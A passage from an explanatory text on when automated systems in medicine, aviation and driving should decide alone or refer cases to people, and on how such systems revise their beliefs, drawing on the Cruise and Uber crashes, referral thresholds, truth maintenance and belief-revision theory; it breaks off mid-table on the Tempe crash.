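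The alarm row is the weak point, because the operator has to approve an action just after a long period in which the computer ran the plant without human input. One purpose of the project was to reduce staffing, which would leave fewer people to make sense of the alarm. The demonstration showed only that the software could detect a failed component in a simple loop of pipes and valves and find another way to keep the loop working. Cetiner and colleagues left the ranking of several valid options to later work.

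They distinguished automation from autonomy. In their view, an automated process makes no decisions; it performs set actions for conditions that its designers listed. An autonomous process has to diagnose the situation, find possible actions and choose among them. But a nuclear plant must stay within limits that the regulator has certified, so even an autonomous controller could take only actions that keep the plant within those limits.

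### The referral rule

In all these schemes, decisions are classified in advance. A system can also sort individual cases as they arrive, deciding those it is likely to get right and passing the rest to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for this in 1970, for machines that recognise printed characters.

Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 10 units, a referral takes somebody's time, counted as a loss of 1 unit, and the person is always right. If the system decides alone, its expected loss is 10 times its chance of error. This is less than the loss from a referral only when the chance of error is below 10%, so the system should decide alone below that threshold and refer the case above it.

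People make mistakes too. If the person is wrong in 4% of cases, a referral costs 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4 units, and the threshold rises to 14%. In general, the system should decide alone when

its chance of error < cost of referral ÷ cost of an error + the person's chance of error

The person's chance of error has to be estimated for the particular case. A doctor who is wrong in 4% of all cases may be wrong in 25% of the difficult ones, and a good system refers the difficult ones. The threshold for those cases is 35%, since referring a case that baffles everyone takes time and gains little.

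The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but on the ward missing an infection is a loss of 10 units and needless treatment is a loss of 1. If we set the loss from a referral at 0.3 units and again assume that the doctor is always right, the program should withhold treatment without asking only when the probability of infection is below 3%. At 3%, the expected loss from a missed infection is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, the same as for a referral. The program should treat without asking only when the probability is above 70%, because at 70% the 30% chance of needless treatment also gives an expected loss of 0.3. Between 3% and 70%, it should call the doctor.

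If a patient has an 8% chance of infection, a program that says "not infected" is 92% likely to be right, so a rule that treats all errors alike might let it decide alone. But the expected loss from that answer is 0.8 units, well over twice the loss from referring the case. A system that is usually right can still have good reason to refer a case if its rare mistakes are serious.

Time affects the rule through the harm caused by waiting for a human decision. For the pilot who has blacked out in a diving fighter, waiting is as harmful as the crash itself. The ratio of the two harms is 1, so the threshold for referral reaches 100% and the rule never favours referral. For a patient whose condition will not change before the morning round, waiting does almost no harm.

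### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the system's own chance of error. Under the first set of costs, suppose the system estimates a 5% chance of error in each of 1,000 cases. It decides them all alone, because the expected 50 errors would cost 500 units and referring the cases would cost 1,000. If the actual error rate is 20%, the system makes 200 errors, which cost 2,000 units. It should have referred every case, even though it followed the rule correctly.

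Developers can test this by grouping past cases by stated probability and counting how often the system was wrong in each group. They should run the test on patients from the hospital that will use the system, because a system that passes at one hospital may fail at another with older patients or a different make of blood analyser. The sepsis scores failed in this way when their thresholds moved between health systems.

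Unfamiliar cases cause more trouble. A program trained on adults may return a 2% chance of error for a small child because its error estimates are based only on adults. The remedy is to check separately whether each case resembles the training data, and to refer it to a human analyst if it doesn't. This check would catch the child, but it would miss a patient whose readings are all familiar and have a new cause, such as a fever caused by a drug introduced last month.

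Referral also requires someone free to take the case. A hospital with ten doctors on duty can handle the first referral of the night more easily than the four-hundredth. As with alarms, each referral adds more strain as the number rises, so the system should then refer fewer cases, or refer first those where a doctor's opinion is likely to help most.

### Learning which cases to refer

A developer can also estimate from past records when the person is likely to do better than the machine. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) at Google described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC works on top of an existing diagnostic program. For each past case, it needs the program's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the diagnosis that later proved correct,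 but not the images themselves. It uses these records to learn at which scores to accept the program's answer and at which to defer to the clinicians.

In UK breast cancer screening, two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. On records from that screening, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial programs tested.

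These results come from old records, in which the clinicians had read a normal mixture of cases. Nobody knew how clinicians would perform if they spent a working day reading only the cases a machine found difficult. Referral also improved results for only three of the five tuberculosis programs, so it doesn't always help. It can help only if the errors of the program and the clinicians follow a pattern that the confidence score reveals.

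Later work has tried sorting on real patients, with more caution. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the reduction in readings had not led to more missed cancers.

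The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the images. The software also never decided alone, because at least one radiologist saw every mammogram. The results support using a risk score to decide how much human attention a case gets. Picking the cases that need no human attention is harder, because a single wrong score could mean that nobody sees a cancer.

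### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco with no one on board to take over. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to one of them. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path, and the taxi hit her too.

The company commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Cruise (2024) released both to its regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines. These are the main events after the taxi first touched her:

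| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning out of step with the others and begins to stop |
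| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

After a collision, the software classified what the vehicle had hit and on which side. For a frontal collision with a person, the response would have been an emergency stop. For a side collision, the milder response was to move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of traffic.

The software got the side wrong because it inferred the point of impact from where it had been tracking the woman just before, when the car's own body hid most of her from its laser sensors. Only her raised leg was in view, pointing towards the next lane. The car might still have stayed where it was, because it had stopped in the outermost lane and had no need to move. But in a second error, its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position.

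Cruise's designers had chosen a cautious default for classifying what the car had hit, but no equally cautious default for the location of the impact. After a collision, the software would treat anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian shortly before the impact, but Exponent concluded that, because of this default, the error did not contribute to the car's second movement.

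The referral rule suggests that the default should have been to stay put. Suppose staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm, through blocked traffic and the risk of another collision, and driving on with a person underneath does 1,000. Moving is then better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 0.1%. Nothing justifies a figure that low when the car has just hit a probable pedestrian and can't see her, whichever side it estimated she was on. Acting on the most likely class was therefore a mistake, as acting on the most plausible diagnosis was for the feverish patient.

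The car was also stationary and had no need to hurry, but it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should have needed approval from the remote staff first, since it had recent evidence of a pedestrian who had been struck and then vanished from its tracking. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would probably still have hit her, but would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

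The car finally stopped because of another classification scheme, in which Cruise's software ranked its own faults in five degraded states. The mildest covered minor malfunctions and let the car finish its shift, while the most severe covered a total loss of driving ability and made it stop in its lane. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and put one wheel out of step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't recognise what they were.

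California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not told it about the second movement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had opened its own investigation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise acknowledged that pulling over when the car should stay still could increase the risk of injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash. Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the case closed, so that claim will not be tested further on public roads.

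### What present rules let a system decide alone

Regulators also sort decisions, though few of their schemes amount to a list of what a machine may do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the system decides and acts, with or without a person who can override it. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2 only. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out four levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), from insight for human decision makers to full autonomy. The NRC called these levels notional and meant them for planning its own work.

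The main test in the FDA's 2026 guidance, described earlier, is whether a health professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them.

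| Rule | Legal force | What it sorts by | What a system may decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA levels | Guidance | How person and system share authority | Nothing beyond human supervision under the 2024 guidance; level 3 awaits its own |
| NRC levels | None, a planning aid | Who makes the decision | The top level describes full autonomy but does not permit it |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding reading of a law | Whether a professional can review the basis, which includes having time to | No general ban, but software that replaces the professional's judgment is a medical device and needs to meet the FDA's rules for one |
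| GDPR Article 22 | Binding | Effect on the person, and whether anyone takes a real part | Minor decisions freely; significant ones only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
| AI Act Article 14 | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, after a postponement | Risk of the use | No general ban, but a person must be able to intervene |

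The schemes use three considerations that also appear in the referral rule. The stakes are the harm an error would do. The time available partly determines the downside of referring a decision to a person. Whether that person can review the system's reasoning affects their chance of error. The rule combines all three, but each regulator tends to use only one or two, which can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a system may decide alone.

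The clearest conflict is over what to do when time is short. Engineers gave Auto GCAS control of the aircraft because the pilot may have no time to act. The FDA treats a lack of time as a reason to regulate software more strictly, because the doctor can't check its advice. Both positions make sense if systems whose decisions can't be reviewed as they happen are examined thoroughly before they go into use. The referral rule alone doesn't require this. A person who can't review the advice is more likely to be wrong, so the rule assigns more cases to the machine, whether or not anyone has tested it.

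Data protection law also makes it hard to automate decisions that are both urgent and high-stakes. Article 22 protects people most where a decision affects them most, and it has no exception for emergencies. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which require either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, so a hospital that wanted software to start treatment without a doctor would need a law written for the purpose, even if waiting for a doctor were more dangerous.

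A decision can be automated, in law or in practice, even when a person takes part in it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a medical decision made by a machine may still count as automated after a doctor signs it. *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article by Eding Yi on air taxis, points out that someone can be formally responsible without the time, information or means to control the outcome. Cruise's remote staff were in that position when they had a video link to a car that was already dragging someone.

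Yi proposes that aviation regulators define which decisions a system may automate, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may take in an emergency subject to later review. This proposal fits the problem better than assigning one level of automation to a whole aircraft or car. California's permit for Cruise to operate without a safety driver covered both routine driving and the seconds after a crash. A narrower permit could have required a remote operator's approval before a car moved again after hitting a possible pedestrian. Cruise's software already treated the object under the car's bumper as a possible pedestrian, so the car would have had the information it needed to wait.

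## How does a system revise its own beliefs?

A remote operator's approval or a referral threshold determines who makes a decision. Whoever makes it relies on the system's beliefs at the time, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

Suppose the ward patient's blood culture grows bacteria, and the program changes infection from "possible" to "confirmed". The next day the laboratory reports that the bacterium is a common skin species and grew in only one of four bottles. It probably entered the sample from her skin when the needle went in. A doctor would drop the diagnosis and go back to the other explanations. A program that can only add beliefs would hold both "infection confirmed" and "the culture was contaminated", and might act on either.

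Ordinary logic gives a system no way to withdraw a conclusion, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows however many facts you add. The system has to remove the bad belief and also undo the steps that depended on it. After the program confirmed an infection, it closed the diagnosis and stopped checking whether the new drug from Monday had caused the patient's fever. Unless it undoes those steps too, she will go on taking a drug that may be making her ill. On a ward with a human analyst, somebody would sooner or later ask why she was still taking it.

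A system must distinguish a belief that was wrong from one that has gone out of date. If a patient's temperature is 38.9 °C at nine o'clock and 37.4 °C at noon, both readings can be correct. A program that treated the second as a correction of the first would erase the record of the fever, which was the main reason for suspecting an infection.

### Truth maintenance

To revise its beliefs, a system can store each one with the reasons for it. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes algorithms that use such records to update a program's beliefs step by step when it retracts a hypothesis. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that one component, the problem solver, draws the inferences and another, the truth maintenance system (TMS), records them.

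A recorded reason, or justification, can list beliefs that must be present and beliefs that must be absent. The second kind lets a program make assumptions, such as "the sample was clean, as long as nothing indicates contamination". On the ward, the records might look like this:

| Belief or goal | Grounds | After the contamination report |
|---|---|---|
| The culture grew bacteria | Laboratory report | Stays |
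| The sample was clean | No sign of contamination | Withdrawn |
| Infection is confirmed | The culture grew bacteria and the sample was clean | Withdrawn |
| The diagnosis is closed | Infection is confirmed | Withdrawn |
| Goal: treat the confirmed infection | Infection is confirmed | Withdrawn |
| Infection is possible | She has a fever, and nothing rules infection out | Stays |
| She had a first antibiotic dose at 10:15 | Drug chart | Stays |

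When the report arrives, the system works through the records:

1. It marks "the sample was clean" as unsupported.
2. It follows the records forward and suspends everything that relied on that belief, directly or through other beliefs.
3. It looks for other grounds for each suspended belief, ignoring any that lead back to the belief itself.
4. It restores the beliefs that have such grounds. The rest stay on file, so the program can bring them back without repeating the reasoning if the laboratory corrects itself.

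Infection falls back to "possible". It does not reach "plausible", because the normal white-cell count is still evidence against it. The program also has to reconsider the treatment decision, which may not change. If the chance of infection is 15%, antibiotics are still the better choice based on the earlier figures.

The ban on circular grounds in step 3 matters in practice. Suppose the program treats an antibiotic prescription as a sign of infection, as Epic's first sepsis model did. It would then infer that the patient has an infection because she is on antibiotics, and keep her on antibiotics because of the infection. The two beliefs could sustain each other even after the culture that led to them had been discredited.

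The records also help when the program finds a contradiction. Dependency-directed backtracking, which Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman published in 1977 and Doyle adopted in his system, traces the contradiction to the assumptions behind it and changes one of them. A simple program instead undoes its latest choice and tries again, so it might change the antibiotic dose when the fault was an assumption about the sample.

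The program must handle the antibiotic dose differently because nobody can undo it. The program can cancel the next dose, but it must keep the fact that she received the first. If it believed she had received an antibiotic only because it had planned to give one, withdrawing the plan would erase the dose from its beliefs. It could then mistake a rash from the antibiotic for something else, or rely too heavily on a later culture that the antibiotic had suppressed. Developers at ATR, a Japanese laboratory working on interpreted telephone calls, met a related problem when an earlier version of their assumption-based system could not correctly represent actions that make something stop being true. Its successor, B-SURE, handles such actions and can represent both what an agent has definitely done and what it might do.

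### Keeping several sets of assumptions

Doyle's system maintains one current set of beliefs, while de Kleer's system labels each belief with the combinations of assumptions under which it holds. (The lecture slides *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* call such a combination an environment.) For example, "infection is confirmed" would carry the label "if the sample was clean", and "a drug reaction is plausible" would carry "if the drug chart is right". When the laboratory reports contamination, the system removes every combination that assumes a clean sample. Beliefs that hold under other combinations are unaffected.

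This allows a program to compare possibilities before it is known which is true. It can check whether it would give antibiotics if the sample were clean, and whether it would if the sample were contaminated. If it would in both cases, it needn't wait for the laboratory to find out which it was.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Twenty doubtful assumptions have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. Systems keep the number down by storing only the smallest combinations that support each belief, but it can still grow quickly. Introducing a collection of workshop talks in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, Paulokat wrote that the theoretical results were promising but that many problems arose when developers tried to join these systems to problem solvers.

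The name "truth maintenance" overstates what the system does, since it has no access to the truth. In a later paper, Doyle called it "reason maintenance" and denied that it kept beliefs consistent "in any important sense". It ensures only that the beliefs fit the recorded justifications. If nobody has specified that two beliefs conflict, the system can keep both.

The records also aren't enough to determine which assumption to drop. The bacterium in the culture is usually a harmless contaminant, but it can cause a real infection in a patient who has had a tube in a vein for several days. The program could therefore give up either "the sample was clean" or "this species is harmless". In *A Truth Maintenance System*, Doyle (1979) stressed that a problem solver has to choose between alternative systems of beliefs, and outlined how it could use rules to guide the choice, though someone still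 has to supply those rules.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Logicians took up the question of what a good choice would look like. In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson treated a set of beliefs as a list of statements together with everything that follows from them. They defined three ways to change it:

- Expansion adds a statement and its consequences, and removes nothing.
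- Contraction gives up a statement, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains.
- Revision adds a statement and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

A program can revise its beliefs by contracting them and then expanding them. To accept "the sample was contaminated", it first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply the sample was clean, and then adds the new statement.

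The theory, usually called AGM after its authors, sets out conditions, or postulates, that any reasonable revision should meet. In words, the main ones are:

1. The revised set contains everything that follows from it.
2. It contains the new information.
3. It contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together.
4. If the new information does not contradict the old beliefs, all of them stay.
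5. The result is consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
6. Two statements that are logically equivalent lead to the same revision.

Two further postulates cover information that arrives in parts. Roughly, learning two facts together should have the same effect as revising by the first and then adding the second, provided the second does not contradict the revised beliefs.

One of the postulates for contraction, recovery, is controversial. It requires that if a program gives up a belief and then takes it back, everything lost with it should return. Suppose the program believes that a patient has a staphylococcal infection, and therefore that she has an infection. Doubts arise about whether she has any infection, so the program gives up both beliefs. A swab then shows that she does have an infection, which is in fact influenza. Under recovery, adding "she has an infection"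 also brings back "she has a staphylococcal infection", and the program may treat a virus with a drug for bacteria. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised counterexamples of this form, and other theories of contraction omit the postulate.

### Which belief should go?

The postulates say what a revision should achieve, but many different revisions meet them. Suppose the program holds three beliefs:

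- The culture grew bacteria.
- The sample was clean.
- Bacteria in a clean blood sample mean an infection.

Together they imply that the patient is infected. If a specialist then establishes that she isn't, the system must give up at least one of the three, and logic alone does not determine which.

Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ranking beliefs by how reluctant the system should be to give them up, which they called epistemic entrenchment. When beliefs conflict, the system gives up the least entrenched first. The rule about bacteria in clean samples should rank high, because giving it up would change the diagnosis of all other patients. The belief that the laboratory read the culture correctly comes next, because such misreadings are rare. Contamination is common, so the system should first give up the belief that the sample was clean.

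The theory places conditions on the ranking, but the designer has to choose it. A program that ranked sensor readings above everything else would rewrite its medical knowledge whenever a sensor failed, while one that ranked them below everything else would reject any reading that conflicted with its existing beliefs.

A single revision starts with beliefs and a ranking but produces only new beliefs, so the program has no ranking to use when the next report arrives. In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997), Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed revising the ranking too. Their conditions govern how the program orders complete descriptions of the situation by plausibility. A report should not change the order of two descriptions that both agree with it, or of two that both conflict with it. If a description that agrees with the report ranked above one that conflicts with it, it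 should stay above, and if the two were tied, it should not fall below.

These conditions still allow many ways of revising beliefs. Suppose the program ranks four descriptions of the patient, from most to least plausible: drug reaction only, neither condition, infection only, both. It then receives two reports, first that she has an infection and then that she has a drug reaction.

| | Cautious policy: move only the best match to the top | Sweeping policy: move every match above every mismatch |
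|---|---|---|
| Order after the first report | Infection only, drug reaction only, neither, both | Infection only, both, drug reaction only, neither |
| Belief after the second report | Drug reaction only | Both |

Both policies satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's conditions. Yet the cautious policy makes the program drop its belief in the infection, even though the second report didn't contradict it. The sweeping policy keeps that belief but gives the latest report so much weight that one mistaken message can reorder everything.

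### Information that deserves rejection

The second postulate requires a system to accept whatever it learns. This makes sense if somebody has already checked the information, but an unsupervised system also receives faulty readings and mistaken messages. Theories of non-prioritised revision drop the postulate. In Makinson's version, screened revision, the system has a core of protected beliefs and ignores any report that contradicts them. In other versions, the system accepts only part of a report, or first judges whether it is credible.

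A ward program might protect from revision the belief that a living patient's temperature is above 30 °C. If a thermometer slips out from under a patient's arm and reads 25 °C, the program ignores the reading and prompts staff for another. But a swimmer rescued from an icy lake can be alive at 25 °C, and the same rule would then make the program reject a correct and critical reading. When designers choose which beliefs to protect, they are making another of the analyst's judgments in advance, for patients they haven't met.

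### Multiplying the odds

A program that uses probabilities doesn't have to accept or reject a report outright. It can shift its belief by an amount that reflects how reliable the report is. Bayes' theorem is simplest in the form of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The infection alarm described earlier goes off for 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, so its strength is 8. A patient with a 2% chance of infection has odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies these odds by 8, which makes them 8 to 49, a probability of 14%.

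Suppose the alarm reaches the program twice, once from the bedside monitor and once through the hospital's record system, which has copied it. If the program treats the copy as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 8 again, which brings them to 64 to 49, a probability of 57%. A third report of the same alarm would raise the probability to 91%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

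The error changes what the program does. At 14%, the best choice was to run the quick test before treating, but at 57% the program would skip the test and treat at once. At 91%, the program could treat without calling the doctor, because the referral rule set the threshold for that at 70%.

The multiplication is sound. A positive result from the quick test also raised the patient's probability of infection from 14% to 57%, which was correct because that test was independent and had the same error rates as the alarm. The strength of a second signal depends on how likely it was once the first had occurred. An exact copy is certain to follow its original, whether or not the patient is infected, so its strength is 1 and it should not change the probability.

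Real signals are often partly redundant. Suppose two alarms both rely on pulse. After the first has gone off, the second goes off for 95% of infected patients and 70% of uninfected ones. The second alarm's strength is then 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, so it raises the probability of infection only from 14% to 18%.

Recording the grounds for each belief helps here too, because a program can then detect that two alarms came from the same monitor. The record has to go back to the original measurements, because two scores from different suppliers may look independent when both depend on one thermometer. Fox and Krause warned that simple rule-based systems could combine uncertainties with little computation only by making severe assumptions of independence, while accounting for every possible interaction might take too much. Influence diagrams are a compromise, because their arrows limit the interactions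 a program has to consider.

### Taking evidence back

A probabilistic program also needs a way to withdraw evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that cultures grow bacteria in 50% of infected patients and, through contamination, in 2% of uninfected ones. A positive culture is then 25 times as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one, and it raises a 15% chance of infection to 82%. If the laboratory later reports that the growth was contamination, the culture is no longer evidence for or against infection, and the probability should return to 15%. A program that stored only the 82% can't calculate how much of it came from the culture. To make the correction, it must have kept the evidence or included contamination in its model from the start.

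Certainty is worse, because no evidence can undo it. If the program had set the probability of infection to 100%, the odds would be infinite, and multiplying them by any strength above zero would leave them infinite. Dennis Lindley advised against assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic does not settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

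### Tracking filters

Vehicles and aircraft apply the same rule many times a second to quantities that keep changing. The best-known method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It holds a best estimate and a variance, the square of its typical error. At each step it predicts the next value and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

weight on the reading = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the reading)

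Suppose a car's filter predicts a gap of 50 metres to the car in front, with a typical error of 2 metres, and its radar measures 44 metres with the same typical error. Both variances are 4, so the weight is one half and the new estimate is 47 metres. The typical error falls to 1.4 metres because the new estimate combines information from both sources.

A filter becomes overconfident when its model allows for too little change in the world. If the designers assumed that the gap would stay constant, each reading appears to make the estimate more precise, and after 100 readings the variance is about 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04. If the car in front then brakes and the radar correctly measures 44 metres, the filter gives that reading a weight of only 1%. The estimate moves by 6 centimetres, from 50 metres to 49.94 metres.

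Many systems protect the filter from faulty sensors by discarding readings too far from the prediction, which can make the problem worse. With a limit of three times the expected difference, this filter would reject any reading more than about 6 metres from its prediction. By the time the gap has closed to 40 metres, it would be rejecting every accurate measurement as faulty.

One remedy is to add some variance at each step, to allow for changes the model leaves out. If the designers add 1 square metre per reading, the weight on new readings settles at about 39% and the estimate soon reflects the braking. But a false reading also moves the estimate further, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. Another remedy is to monitor the prediction errors. A single reading 6 metres short of the prediction may be a sensor fault, but ten in a row suggest that the prediction is wrong.

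Copied evidence causes overconfidence here as well. If two vehicles exchange their estimates of a third one's position, each may receive its own data back and count it again. In *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997), Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a way to merge estimates whose overlap is unknown. Their method gives a less precise answer to avoid overstating its precision.

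### Can any way of forming beliefs work?

So far the question has been how to revise beliefs well. A designer may want to ask first whether the sensors and knowledge planned for a system could ever support good enough beliefs. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, gives this question a mathematical form. (Doxastic means "relating to belief".)

A belief here is a set of alternative realities that the system considers possible, each with a past, a present and possible futures. A "belief formation" is a rule that turns the observations so far and built-in knowledge into a belief. The system simulates its options within the alternative realities and picks an action that belongs to a best strategy in all of them. It counts as autonomous-decisive if it always chooses this way and does as well as a system that decides directly from the same observations.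 Rakow contrasts this with an automatic system, which follows rules fixed in advance.

The main example is a car whose first goal is to avoid a collision and whose second is to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the oncoming car is fast, because it will be out of the way in time, but would cause a collision if it is slow. The first car can see only the other's colour, and it has the built-in belief that red cars are fast and blue ones slow. At a distance, its sensor swaps the two colours, so it starts with a false belief. The sensor works correctly at close range, and the car revises its belief in time to choose well.

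Rakow proved that a computer can determine whether any adequate belief formation exists for a given design, and construct one if it does. The proof replaces each of the system's possible actions with the beliefs that would justify it. A known method then searches for a strategy that succeeds whatever the surroundings do. If none exists, better software for interpreting the data won't be enough, and the designers need to change the system's sensors, knowledge, range of possible beliefs or goals.

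Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, sets a higher standard by requiring the system to do as well as one that can observe the whole truth. Rakow also looks for the smallest sufficient combinations of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs, which could help a designer decide which sensors to leave out.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The designers have a formal model of the system's surroundings, and the proof treats it as the truth.
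- The system can hold only a finite number of different beliefs.
- The surroundings behave like an opponent, so a strategy has to work in the worst case, however unlikely.
- In the 2023 version, the system never forms a belief that leaves it without a single best action.

The last assumption leaves out much of what makes decisions on the ward difficult. The patient may have an infection or a drug reaction, and each calls for a different treatment. Rakow gives a comparable case of a car that doesn't know whether the filling station is to its left or right. The car can't decide, so its designers have to give it more information or a weaker goal, such as choosing the safe option when in doubt. The theory has no probabilities for weighing one possibility against another.

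The search can also take a very long time. In the worst case, its running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Rakow intends the search for early design, with simple, abstract models, and leaves differences between the model and the real world to later stages.

### When the truth is not among the possibilities

Cignarale and Kuznets (2023) address that gap in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, which studies agents that discover, while running, that one of their design assumptions was false. In their example, two agents each receive a number and know that the two numbers are consecutive. The first has 1 and the second has 2. The first agent announces at once that it knows the other's number. This seems impossible to the second, because an agent holding 1 should be unable to tell whether the other number is 0 or 2. But the first agent's counting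 starts at 1, while the second assumed that everybody's starts at 0.

Ordinary methods of revision would leave the second agent with contradictory beliefs, or lead it to dismiss the first as faulty. Cignarale and Kuznets let it replace the assumption instead. They offer guidelines for choosing the replacement, but acknowledge that a design mistake usually has several possible repairs and that nothing determines which is right. The method also works only when a contradiction arises.

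Sometimes a false belief produces no contradiction. In another of Rakow's examples, the car's sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and the car treats its readings as correct. When a slow blue car approaches, the system identifies it as red, concludes that it is fast, and turns into its path. Each step is rational given what the system believes, yet it makes the worst possible decision every time. An engineer who knew about the fault could add a crude rule to reverse the car's choices. The resulting automatic system would act irrationally by its own beliefs, but it would be safer. Rakow also constructs a car that is wrong about the colour throughout but acts as well as if it knew the truth, because its other errors cancel out the first.

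Suppose a clerk swapped the ward patient's wristband with another patient's on admission. The alarm from her own bedside monitor indicates a 14% chance of infection. Two blood tests with the quick test's error rates then come back negative, but the blood is the other patient's. The program correctly reduces the probability to 3.5% and then to 0.8%. Its records are consistent, and nobody listed "the wristband is hers" as an assumption it could withdraw. The referral rule lets the program withhold treatment without calling a doctor because the probability is now below 3%. A third negative result would lower it to 0.2% while her infection went untreated.

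## What has gone wrong when systems revised their beliefs?

In the case of the swapped wristband, the program calculated correctly but used evidence from another patient. Real systems have also failed in other ways. In one fatal crash, the software had good enough evidence but discarded part of it.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Revising too readily | One normal temperature makes the program drop infection, although the patient took a fever-lowering drug an hour earlier |
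| Revising too slowly | She recovers, but the program's estimate of her risk stays high and she stays on antibiotics |
| Revising on bad evidence | The program counts a copied alarm as a second alarm |
| Revising without following through | The program withdraws "infection confirmed" but leaves the next dose on the schedule |

Autoland inferred too readily that two silent pilots were incapacitated. MCAS was too slow to revise its estimate, because it never treated the captain's repeated corrections as evidence against its sensor. Cruise's taxi inferred the side of the impact from poor evidence, a brief view of one raised leg.

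Fixing one failure can cause another, as with the tracking filter and its false readings, so designers can't simply increase or reduce how much a system revises its beliefs.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was walking her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software inferred about her. Radar detected her first, and after that the software classified her using lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

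| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere and along the next lane, changing each time |
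| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
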